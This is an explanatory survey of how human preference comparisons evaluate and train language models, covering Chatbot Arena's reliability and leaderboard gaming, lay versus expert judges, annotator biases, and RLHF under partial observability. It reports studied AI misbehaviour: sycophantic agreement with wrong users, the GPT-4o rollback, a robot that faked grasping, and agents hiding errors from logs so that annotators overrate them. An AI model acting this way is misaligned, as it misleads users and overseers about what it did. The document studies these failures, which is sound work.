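| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Voters and expert 2 | 83% | 71% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | The two experts | 79% | 76% |

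The sample is small, but it suggests that voters can identify the better model overall, and that their vote on a particular pair is a much less reliable guide to which answer an expert would choose. The votes are still good enough to rank models, because errors that go in both directions average out over thousands of votes.

Voters also understated how much better the stronger model was. They preferred GPT-4-Turbo to Llama 2 13B 81% of the time, while the two experts preferred it 89% and 87% of the time. These rates correspond to a lead of about 250 Elo points for the voters and 330 to 370 for the experts.

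Surge AI is far more critical. It disagreed with 52% of the 500 votes it examined from the site, and gives examples in which voters chose an impressive answer over a correct one. Surge sells human-labelled data, so it benefits if developers stop trusting free votes. But agreement may really be lower for newer models, because their answers are closer in quality than those of GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2 13B were.

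### Can developers game the ranking?

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed about 2 million battles and concluded that the site favoured a few large developers. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They objected mainly that some companies could test many unreleased versions of a model, publish the best one's score and withdraw the rest. They found 10 such versions from Google, none from academic laboratories, and 27 from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4.

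Choosing the best of several noisy scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good. If measured scores vary around the true one with standard deviation s, the highest is on average too high by 0.56s for two versions, 1.54s for ten and about 2s for 27. Singh and colleagues tested two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, and one scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them.

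LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the two copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. This is right, but a developer with many entries could exploit that noise.

The two sides disagree more about how much a developer could gain. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points for ten versions in one passage, but about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena replied that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new people vote on the released model.

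LMArena's estimate is more plausible if luck is the only cause of the gain. In the November 2026 standings, a model with about 4,000 votes had a margin of ±10, which makes s about 5. The best of 27 identical versions would then gain about 10 points. A gain of 100 points from ten versions would require an s of about 65, so the versions would have to differ in how much voters liked them. Still, a gain of 10 points can matter, because only 10 points separated fourth place from tenth in those standings.

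LMArena argues that any larger gain has to come from real improvements, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. But its votes can only show which version voters like best, and in the case of Meta's Llama 4, that was not the model Meta released. In a statement reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), the site's operators said Meta should have made clearer that its entry was customised for human preference. The Decoder's *Popular AI benchmark LMArena allegedly favors large providers, study claims* reports that the ordinary version did much worse. New votes would not have corrected the first score, because people really did prefer the customised version.

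The operators also said they publish only the score of the model a company releases. This reply disappointed Willison, because a company could still test dozens of versions and use their scores to choose which one to release.

Companies can also learn from the prompts that visitors type. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third. To see whether such data helps, they fine-tuned models on different mixtures. When they raised the share of Arena data from 0% to 70%, the win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but performance on other tasks improved little. LMArena objects that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed prompts with an AI model as the judge, so the result can't show for certain how people would vote. Still, it gives reason to suspect that a model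 can get better at Arena's questions without getting better in general.

A last criticism concerns models that leave the site. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had, without notice, almost stopped appearing, although the official list of retired models had only 47 names. The Bradley–Terry model can compare two AI models that were never paired, but only through opponents they share, so removing models can make the scores less reliable. LMArena promised to mark retired models and, if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, to label the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived.

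### The leaderboard in 2026

Arena reported more than 10 million monthly users, 82 million votes and annualised revenue of $100 million in June 2026. Mehr News' *رتبه بندی مدلهای هوش مصنوعی* reports 7.9 million votes on 394 models for the main text ranking in August. According to LMArena (2026), the company earns its money by selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses. OpenAI, Google and xAI use its evaluations, so it now ranks the products of companies it also serves.

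Its rankings vary by task. No OpenAI model was in the top ten for text in mid-November 2026, but GPT-6 Astra was fifth for web development.

In July 2026 Arena addressed the errors that voters miss. It extracted more than 2 million factual claims from models' answers, labelled them true or false, and built a ranking that combines these labels with the votes. Factual accuracy counts for 25% by default. However, Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) explains that users have to switch this ranking on, so the ranking they see first still depends on preference alone.

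Voters have also become harder to please. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. The share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Among 14 pairs that were often compared in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Individual voters also became harsher, although the researchers could identify them only by network address.

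Yet the stronger model in each pair won the same share of the decisive votes throughout 2024. This is an advantage of comparisons over grades, because a preference for one model over another keeps its meaning even when the meaning of a grade like "acceptable" changes, as it did between 2023 and 2024. Deciding whether a model is good enough to use still takes an absolute verdict. Chen and colleagues suggest correcting such verdicts by having people judge the same unchanged models in every period, which removed most of the drift in the verdicts when they tried it.

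### Where ordinary readers and experts disagree

In 2023 Arnav Gudibande and others at Berkeley published *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, in which they fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers. In blind comparisons, crowd workers rated about 70% of these models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

The researchers also tested the models on questions with known answers. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions people had typed into Google, a 13-billion-parameter model got about 20% right before it was trained to imitate ChatGPT and 15% afterwards. ChatGPT got 31%. The imitation models had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, and crowd workers largely failed to notice that the models' factual accuracy had not improved. A team that relied only on the crowd's ratings would have concluded that its model had nearly caught up with ChatGPT.

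A factual benchmark can settle that kind of disagreement, but literature has no equivalent, so evaluators have to decide whose taste counts. In 2024 Brian Porter and Edouard Machery tested how readers respond to poems that ChatGPT 3.5 wrote in the style of ten well-known poets, including Shakespeare, Dickinson and Plath. They used the first poems the model produced rather than picking the best. In one experiment, 1,634 people tried to tell these poems from the poets' own and were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. In another, 696 people rated poems on qualities such as beauty and rhythm, and generally rated the AI poems higher.

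Porter and Machery think that readers liked the AI poems because they were easier to understand, and that readers took the difficulty of the human poems as a sign that a machine had written them. About 90% of the participants in the first experiment read poetry a few times a year at most. The study had no group of poets or critics, so it can't show how far experts would have disagreed with these readers. Readers rated the poems one at a time, so comparing poems didn't cause the preference for simpler ones.

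In *Art or Artifice?* (2024), Tuhin Chakrabarty and others asked ten creative-writing experts to judge 48 short stories using 14 yes-or-no tests, such as whether the characters are complex. Stories from the *New Yorker* passed about 85% of the tests, compared with about 30% for stories by the best of three AI models.

In a 2025 study, Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon compared the judgements of expert and lay readers. Writers who had or were completing a master's degree in creative writing produced short passages in the style of 50 award-winning authors, and AI models did the same. Then 28 expert and 131 lay readers chose between pairs of passages without knowing who had written them. When the models worked from a prompt alone, experts strongly preferred the human writing, with an odds ratio for quality of 0.13 (1 would mean no preference, and lower numbers favour the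 human writers). Lay readers' judgements were mixed.

The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT on each author's complete works. This time experts preferred the AI passages, with odds ratios of 1.87 for quality and 8.16 for fidelity to the author's style. Lay readers' preferences shifted the same way. The experts couldn't see which passages were AI-written, and their preference changed when the writing did, so they don't simply dislike machine writing. They were also much better than lay readers at spotting the flaws in the earlier passages.

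### How predictable is a preference for a story?

In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) tested whether a program could learn to predict readers' tastes in fiction, which would be impossible if those tastes were arbitrary. They used pairs of stories that people had written for the same prompt on a Reddit forum, and treated the story with more upvotes as the preferred one. They kept only pairs in which the winner had been posted later, so that it hadn't won by having more time to collect votes. They also required a clear difference in upvotes and balanced the pairs for length.

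The best general-purpose AI judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the Reddit users on 73% of the 2,480 test pairs. Reward models that Fein and colleagues trained on 43,827 other pairs reached 78%. Popular taste is therefore fairly predictable, at least when one story is clearly more popular.

It's less certain that these reward models learned to recognise good writing in general. In another test, AI models wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and a reward model picked the best and worst for each prompt. Crowd workers preferred the story it rated best only 56.4% of the time. The same reward model was close to chance on four of five other writing benchmarks that Chakrabarty and others had assembled, mostly with expert labels. One of those four used votes from Arena, so a difference between lay and expert taste can't fully explain the result. The texts also differed, since many were AI-written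 or edited drafts. Still, a developer who trained a model to score well on this reward model couldn't assume that experts, or even other crowds, would like the results.

### Comparisons between professionals

GDPval, the OpenAI benchmark whose timings appeared earlier, uses comparisons, but experts make them. It covers 44 occupations in nine sectors of the American economy, from lawyers and nurses to film editors. The full set has 1,320 tasks, of which OpenAI published 220. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, supplied the necessary files and produced a finished piece of work for each. Other professionals reviewed every task several times before it entered the benchmark.

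Judges compare a model's work with that of a professional in their own occupation, without knowing which is which, and can call the two equally good. They don't need a detailed marking scheme for every kind of legal brief, care plan or spreadsheet, and they can weigh qualities that a scheme might omit, such as whether a client could follow the document.

OpenAI usually reports the share of tasks on which a model wins or ties. In September 2025 the best result was 47.6%, for Claude Opus 4.1, while GPT-5 reached 38.8%. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

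These figures don't mean that a model could do 83% of a professional's job. The tasks come with full instructions and the model gets one attempt, whereas much professional work consists of finding out what a client wants. Because ties count as successes, a second professional of equal skill would also score above 50%. A win rate also counts every loss equally, though one catastrophic error might matter more to an employer than many small wins. Experts who examined GPT-5's failures for OpenAI classed roughly 3% as catastrophic, a category for errors such as giving a wrong diagnosis or recommending fraud.

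Two expert graders gave the same verdict about 71% of the time. If their errors are independent, each is right about 82% of the time. Random errors pull a win rate towards 50%, so they would make a much better or much worse model look closer to the professionals than it is. An automated grader that OpenAI built agreed with the experts 66% of the time, only slightly less than they agreed with each other. OpenAI presented it as a cheaper option for early testing and didn't claim that it could replace expert graders.

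The comparison format saves experts from writing marking schemes, but GDPval still needs them to write the tasks and reference answers and to judge the results. Experts can reuse a reference answer, but they have to make new judgements for each new model. Judging a task takes 27% as long as doing it, so even with one judge per task, experts will have spent longer judging than writing by the time they have tested a fourth model. As models improve and developers release them more often, most of the expert labour shifts from writing to judging.

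Research is harder to evaluate this way because few people may understand a new question well enough to judge the answer. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and others tried to find the best possible judges. They gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished machine learning papers and asked the papers' authors to assess the results. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar outcome.

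Two cases can't establish how often AI research fails, and authors may favour their own way of answering a question. But these authors had already worked through the question, so they were well placed to judge whether a result answered it. A reader without that background could have confirmed that the code ran and the paper looked complete, and might well have accepted the paper.

### What can a crowd measure?

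Crowd comparisons work best when the voters are the people the answers are meant for. Their votes are direct evidence of whether career advice is clear and appealing, for example, and an expert who disagreed with them would probably be wrong. Votes also work for ranking chatbots on everyday requests, if developers submit the same models they release. Such a ranking is reliable for large differences in score but not for gaps of a few points.

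The choice of voters still matters. *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage* (Gu, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 100,000 comparisons on a rival leaderboard run by Scale AI and found that people in different professions prefer different models. A law firm would learn more from a few hundred lawyers' votes than from a million votes by the general public. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* describes Arena Expert, a ranking based only on the hardest prompts from expert users. These users know more about what they asked, but they may still vote without checking the answer.

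Factual accuracy needs a separate check, as Gudibande's imitation models showed. For simple claims, a fact-checker with a search engine can do this without training in the subject. Judging professional work and original research requires someone who could have done the task, because the important flaw is often an omission, such as a missing clause in a contract. The choice of judges for fiction depends on the purpose, since ordinary readers are better at telling a publisher what will sell, while experts are better at identifying a prize-winning novel.

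An evaluator who can't afford experts for every comparison can have them judge a random sample of the answer pairs the crowd has judged. If the two groups prefer the same model by about the same margin, the crowd's votes are probably good enough for the rest. Otherwise, collecting more votes from the same crowd won't help, because it reduces random error but not the crowd's bias.

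## What do annotators reward besides quality?

Annotators tend to favour answers that are long, sound confident or agree with the user, even when the alternative is just as good. These biases are mostly small, but they matter because a comparison records a choice without the reason for it. A reward model therefore learns to give higher scores for any feature that winning answers tend to share, and training an AI on those scores can turn a slight bias into a strong habit.

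Suppose two answers correctly explain how to descale a kettle. One takes 80 words, and the other takes 160 because it repeats itself. An annotator picks the longer one, perhaps because it looks more thorough or because its first sentence is clearer, but the dataset records the choice without the reason for it.

If longer answers win 55.7% of such pairs, and the reward model detects no other difference between winners and losers, it minimises its loss by scoring the longer answer ln(0.557/0.443), or about 0.23, higher. Training on this reward then magnifies the preference for length. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, a model that was initially equally likely to write either answer would end up writing the longer one about ten times as often as the shorter one.

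### Longer answers

The 55.7% figure comes from the WebGPT comparisons. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) used these comparisons, technical answers ranked by upvotes, and conversations with machine-made labels to test how much of the improvement from RLHF is due to length. They ran RLHF on each dataset with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model.

On the WebGPT data, the reward model tended to give longer answers higher scores, with an average correlation of 0.72 between score and length among eight answers to the same question. Reinforcement learning increased the average answer length from 100 tokens to 230. Among answers of similar length, only 2% of the gain in reward remained, compared with 27% for the conversations and 53% for the technical answers, which were already close to the length limit before training.

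The researchers then replaced the learned reward with one that depended only on how close an answer came to a target length. On the WebGPT questions, the resulting model beat the SFT model 56% of the time, almost matching the 58% with the learned reward. However, the judges were AI models simulating annotators, so this is weaker evidence about people.

Length alone also doesn't explain the judges' choices. When the researchers sampled eight answers from the SFT model and submitted the longest, it won only 48% of the time, even though answers chosen this way were longer than those of the length-trained model. Training for length must have changed something besides length.

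To see why such a weak preference for length had such a large effect, Singhal and colleagues tracked how confidently the reward model ranked each training pair. Its confidence was low for most pairs. When it was confident, it usually ranked the longer response higher, and it did so in most of its confident mistakes too. Length is easy to detect in any pair, unlike accuracy.

Attempts to correct for length have had mixed results. One method is to balance the data so that longer answers win no more often than shorter ones. This worked well on the technical answers, where the trained model wrote less than the SFT model and beat standard RLHF 57% of the time. On the WebGPT data, it reduced the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On the conversations, it hardly changed the correlation with length. Another method, subtracting a length penalty from the reward,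 made training fail on two of the three datasets.

Evaluators can also adjust for length afterwards, as Stiennon and colleagues did with Reddit summaries. Chatbot Arena introduced a similar adjustment for length and formatting in 2024. But these corrections can't distinguish padding from useful detail, so a summary that wins because it is longer and covers more of the important points may lose credit it deserves.

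### Confident answers

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes. They gave models hidden instructions to answer cautiously or assertively. They then asked crowd workers to mark each answer for several kinds of error, checking facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers also checked a sample of the answers themselves.

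| Style of answer | Factual errors according to crowd workers | Factual errors according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers got the order backwards, reporting the most errors in the cautious answers, which had the fewest. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they probably made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers checked only 300 answers, about 60 in each of five styles, so their error rates are rough. The figures also exclude refusals, which were much more common when a model had to be cautious.

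Other crowd workers rated overall quality from 1 to 5, and their ratings correlated at 0.68 with how assertive an answer seemed. Hosking and colleagues note that this doesn't show which caused the other, since good answers may sound more confident. Workers also saw two answers at a time but rated each one separately, so the study doesn't measure how much tone affects a direct choice between them.

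Having annotators rate accuracy, relevance and other qualities separately might help, because the overall ratings in the study gave factual errors much less weight than refusals. But a confident tone still misled the crowd workers in the table, who were already judging factual errors separately.

An annotator's general impression of an answer also affects their ratings of its specific qualities. Hosking and colleagues included some answers that belonged to a different prompt. Workers should have marked these as irrelevant but no less factual, yet they reported more factual errors in them. Asking about specific errors still helped somewhat, because people who had checked for them gave overall scores that reflected those errors more closely. Hosking and colleagues suggest that trained annotators with precise instructions could reduce the problem further.

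### Agreement with the user

In AI research, sycophancy is a model's tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways, especially by agreeing with users who are wrong. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found it in all five assistants tested. For example, when a user questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

To test whether comparisons encourage this, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of crowd workers' choices. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. The researchers then predicted the workers' choices from these features, using a formula in which each feature raises or lowers the log-odds that an answer is chosen.

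Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer won, though not always the best. Truthfulness also helped an answer win. No single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points when the others were equal.

In a second experiment, crowd workers chose between an answer that agreed with a misconception and one that corrected it and explained why. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The test was hard because they had no internet access and each sycophantic answer was the most convincing of 4,096 attempts. The workers didn't hold the misconceptions themselves, so the result shows that they could be persuaded rather than flattered.

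The reward model used to train Claude 2 was also unreliable. On the hardest misconceptions, it preferred the sycophantic answer to the explained correction 45% of the time. Some forms of sycophancy, but not all, increased during reinforcement learning against this reward model. The model being trained was already sycophantic when that stage began, so comparisons can't be the only cause. Adding a request for truthful answers to the conversation that the reward model scored led it to select less sycophantic answers.

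Newer models have the same problem. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which models from seven families agreed with a user's incorrect opinion 63.7% of the time on average, with rates ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%.

However, agreeing with the user is often correct, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had an AI grader assess how much an answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. They used it on three human preference datasets: HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries.

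The two answers in a pair most often agreed with the user equally. When they differed, annotators preferred the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. The table shows how this varied with the user's claim. Each figure is the percentage of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable.

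| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Chatbot Arena is the only dataset where annotators prefer agreement about as strongly when the user is wrong as when the user is right, which is what we would expect if they simply liked agreement. Its voters are the users themselves, who may enjoy being told they are right, but the datasets also differ in other ways that could explain the gap.

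If most users' claims are correct, the answers annotators prefer will usually agree with the user for good reason, but a reward model trained on those preferences may also reward agreement with incorrect claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose balancing the data with enough cases where the user needs correcting, and recruiting more representative annotators. Their experiments measure the problem but don't test these remedies.

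Inappropriate agreement also has causes that better comparisons would not remove. Across 14 models, putting a profile of the user right before the question raised it by about 7 percentage points. AI judges can also contribute. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with grading criteria that emphasised values such as empathy, it agreed inappropriately about 3 points more often than with criteria that played those values down.

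### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, because the update had made the model too eager to please. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted to focusing too much on short-term feedback. Its longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

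OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once. The update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Neither account reports an experiment isolating the effect of the thumbs data, so it isn't clear how much that data contributed.

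A thumbs-up rates a single answer, so this wasn't a failure of comparisons as such. But like a comparison, a thumbs-up records approval and not the reason for it, and it comes from the person the model is trained to please.

The update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well. The trial relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it was poorly suited to detecting whether people liked the model for the wrong reasons.

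OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, give long-term satisfaction more weight and treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch. It still considers the thumbs data useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thinks using thumbs-up data at all is risky.

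### Labels without a settled preference

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some labels don't express any preference, not even one for long or agreeable answers. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, sometimes to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. People also form opinions on the spot, so their answers depend on wording and context.

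The researchers looked for both patterns in two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, where people had scored items from 0 to 100. They collected cases in which the same person had scored very similar items, and counted a difference of at least 15 points as inconsistent. The scores were inconsistent in 20% of cases in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms.

In 44 of the PRISM cases, the annotator gave different scores to the same prompt and answer. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that 25 of these showed no real preference, as when one person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They classed another 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. For example, someone gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

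These cases show that such labels exist, but the researchers classified only cases that were already inconsistent, so 25 out of 44 isn't an estimate of how common such labels are overall. Some annotators may also have been careless, although Ghafouri and colleagues say inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks. The evidence comes from scores rather than comparisons, and they accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

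In PluriHarms, where annotators rated how harmful prompts are, leaving out the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half gave scores about 13 points higher on average. Their consistency doesn't prove that they were better judges, because an annotator who scores almost everything near 100 will be very consistent whether or not the prompts are harmful.

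Labels like these do more harm than random ones if they depend on something irrelevant, such as wording or the order of the answers, because the reward model can learn the pattern.

An "unsure" option could keep some of these labels out of the data. In Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, annotators who could answer "none" expressed no preference 20% of the time. But even with this option, two annotators chose opposite answers on 19% of the pairs. Someone who has just constructed a preference may also feel too sure of it to choose "none".

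When an annotator picks neither answer, developers also have to decide whether the annotator found them equally good or couldn't tell which was better. The reward model should be trained to give both answers the same score only in the first case, because the second gives no information about their quality.

### What disagreement means

Suppose a user's dog has died, and 100 annotators split evenly between a consoling reply and a practical one. They may want different things from a chatbot, interpret "helpful" differently, or have no preference and choose at random. A reward model that fits these votes scores the two replies equally whatever the reason for the split, although each reason calls for a different remedy. Real differences in values may justify training separate models for different users, whereas confusion about "helpful" calls for clearer instructions. Ghafouri and colleagues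 point out that asking people the same question twice won't reveal this confusion, because someone can apply an unusual interpretation consistently.

Developers sometimes discard pairs of answers on which annotators disagree, assuming those pairs are ambiguous. Dsouza and Kovatchev tested this assumption with 33 computer science students and 720 pairs. Two students judged each pair, both by comparing the answers and by rating each one from 1 to 5. If disagreement came mainly from ambiguous answers, the students should have disagreed on the same pairs with both methods.

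The pairs that caused strong disagreement in one format mostly didn't cause it in the other. The overlap between the two sets was only 0.25, on a scale where 1 would mean they were identical. Comparing answers wasn't clearly more reliable than rating them. The students' preferences had a kappa of 0.40 when they compared answers and 0.38 when the researchers inferred preferences from the ratings. The study was small and deliberately left "quality" undefined, so agreement might be higher with detailed instructions.

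Discarding the disputed pairs raised agreement from 0.43 to 0.72 on how much better one answer was, but removing disagreement always raises agreement, whether or not the remaining labels are accurate. Discarding disputed pairs can also remove minority preferences, which some researchers try to preserve by training reward models to distinguish between groups of users. Dsouza and Kovatchev cite a 2024 project by Poddar and others in which this approach outperformed existing methods by 10% to 25%.

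## What happens when annotators cannot check what they judge?

Annotators who can't check answers have to choose the one that looks right, and a model trained on their choices learns to write answers that look right. Hiring more annotators doesn't solve the problem, because a convincing mistake can fool most people. In one experiment, people accepted more of a model's wrong answers after RLHF, although a later critique found serious flaws in how the researchers had trained the model.

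### Three reasons a check can fail

The simplest reason annotators cannot check an output is lack of time. Suppose a chatbot summarises a 60-page lease and says the tenant can leave after six months. Any careful reader could find the relevant clause, but an annotator with five minutes for each comparison won't read the whole lease.

Annotators may also know too little to check an answer. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had an AI model insert errors into good answers. In one example, the original answer gives a database command that deletes inactive accounts. The altered version leaves out the condition about inactivity, so it deletes every account. A programmer could spot this in seconds, but someone who doesn't know the language might not be able to tell which command is safe, even after studying both for a long time.

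Finally, the annotator may not see the facts that matter. If an AI agent reports that it has booked a hotel, the annotator can read the message but may have no access to the hotel's records. Without those records, more time or expertise wouldn't help the annotator check the booking.

In 2017, OpenAI trained a simulated robot to grasp an object by having people judge its attempts from video. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The people knew what grasping looks like, but they couldn't judge depth in a flat image. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to estimate.

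When annotators lack time or expertise, a developer can pay them to spend longer on each answer or hire people who know the subject. When they lack evidence, the developer has to notice that something is missing and then change what annotators see. This was manageable with one robot hand in a simulation, but it is harder with an AI agent that searches the web, runs programs and edits files before it reports back.

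### How hidden facts change what a model learns

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out mathematically what RLHF teaches a model when annotators see only part of what it does. Write s for everything that happened in one attempt at a task, G(s) for its true value, and o for what the annotator saw. The annotator has to guess what happened, and gives each possibility s a probability B(s | o). The attempt then appears to be worth

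V(o) = Σ B(s | o) · G(s),

where the sum runs over everything that could have happened. The annotator compares two attempts by their apparent values, using the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(attempt 1 preferred) = σ(V(o₁) − V(o₂)).

Standard RLHF treats these choices as evidence about G, but Lang and colleagues show that it learns V instead, even with unlimited comparisons, if the same events always look the same to the annotator. The model then learns to maximise how good its work looks.

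In their main example, an AI agent installs software while the annotator reads a log of what happened. The agent can add an instruction that keeps error messages out of the log. To illustrate this with invented numbers, suppose a failed installation is worth −5 and not attempting one is worth 0. If the log shows an error, the annotator values the attempt at −5. If the log shows nothing, the agent may have skipped the installation or hidden a failure. An annotator who thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure values the empty log at

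0.1 × (−5) + 0.9 × 0 = −0.5.

Hiding the error therefore makes a failure look 4.5 points better than it is. The annotator's estimate may have been reasonable at the start, when few empty logs had errors behind them. As training teaches the agent to hide errors, a larger share of empty logs will have one, and an annotator who still assumes 10% will be wrong increasingly often.

Lang and colleagues say a model shows deceptive inflation if it looks better to annotators than an ideal model does and they overestimate it more. The definition doesn't require the model to intend to deceive.

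A model may also do worse work to stop suspicious annotators from underestimating it, which is called overjustification. In another example, a successful installation leaves no trace in the log by default, so the annotator suspects that the agent skipped it. The agent can dispel the suspicion by printing a long, detailed log that the annotator would rather not see. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

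They prove that if the model that looks best isn't the one that is best, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. For any model, the average apparent value minus the average true value equals the average overestimation minus the average underestimation. The model that RLHF favours has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the ideal model, so this difference is larger for it. That is possible only if annotators overestimate it more, underestimate it less, or both. The proof also applies to DPO, because DPO is trained on the same choices.

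A developer who knew exactly what annotators believed when they saw each log could correct for those beliefs and try to recover G. Lang and colleagues tested this in four small simulations in which standard RLHF had gone wrong. The correction produced the best behaviour in three of them, though they attributed one of those successes to luck.

In the fourth, the comparisons lacked the necessary information, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent had switched off error messages. Annotators' choices can therefore be used to estimate only an average value for the two cases, however many they make.

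These are deliberately simple examples with a simulated annotator, so they show how the failure can arise but not how often it does. The correction is also far from practical use, because developers don't know what annotators believe about the things they can't see, and those beliefs will vary between annotators.

### Why more annotators do not help

Developers often deal with unreliable labels by collecting several and taking the majority. This works well if annotators make independent mistakes. If each is right 85% of the time, the chance that at least three out of five are right is

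10(0.85)³(0.15)² + 5(0.85)⁴(0.15) + (0.85)⁵ ≈ 0.97.

The French mathematician Condorcet published the general version of this argument in 1785, as an analysis of decisions by majority vote. It works in reverse when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. Suppose a chatbot's false answer about two medicines is so well explained that it fools 60% of people. Each annotator then has a 40% chance of being right, and the chance that a majority of five is right is

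10(0.4)³(0.6)² + 5(0.4)⁴(0.6) + (0.4)⁵ ≈ 0.32.

A single annotator would have done better than a panel of 11, which is right only 25% of the time, or a panel of 101, which is right about 2% of the time. A larger panel measures more precisely what most annotators believe, but in this case most of them believe something false.

The developer might not notice, because overall accuracy can still rise. Suppose that 10% of the pairs in a dataset contain a persuasive falsehood like this one, and that annotators are right 85% of the time on the rest. Using panels of five instead of single annotators raises overall accuracy from 80.5% to 90.8%, but lowers accuracy on the pairs with a persuasive falsehood from 40% to 32%.

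Agreement between annotators doesn't reveal the problem either. If a falsehood fools 90% of annotators, two independent annotators will agree 82% of the time, and the comparison will look like one of the easier ones.

Switching to expert annotators can help where adding more lay annotators doesn't. On the question about medicines, one pharmacist would be more useful than 101 laypeople. But a hundred robotics experts watching the video of the simulated hand from the same angle would have had as much trouble judging depth as everyone else.

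### How training amplifies a small majority

If 60% of annotators prefer the false answer, the reward model that fits their votes best gives it a lead of

ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41.

If the starting model was equally likely to write either answer and the KL penalty is β = 0.1, the odds in favor of the false answer after training are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1. The model then gives the false answer about 98% of the time, even though four in ten annotators chose the true one.

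Majority votes make this worse. If the developer trains on the verdicts of five-person panels, the false answer wins 68% of the time instead of 60%. With the same β, the trained model gives the true answer only about once in 2,100 attempts.

Falsehoods that were rare at first can also become common. If the starting model gave the false answer 1% of the time, training on the original 60:40 votes raises this to 37%. A larger β would limit this increase, but the model would also improve less on questions where annotators were right.

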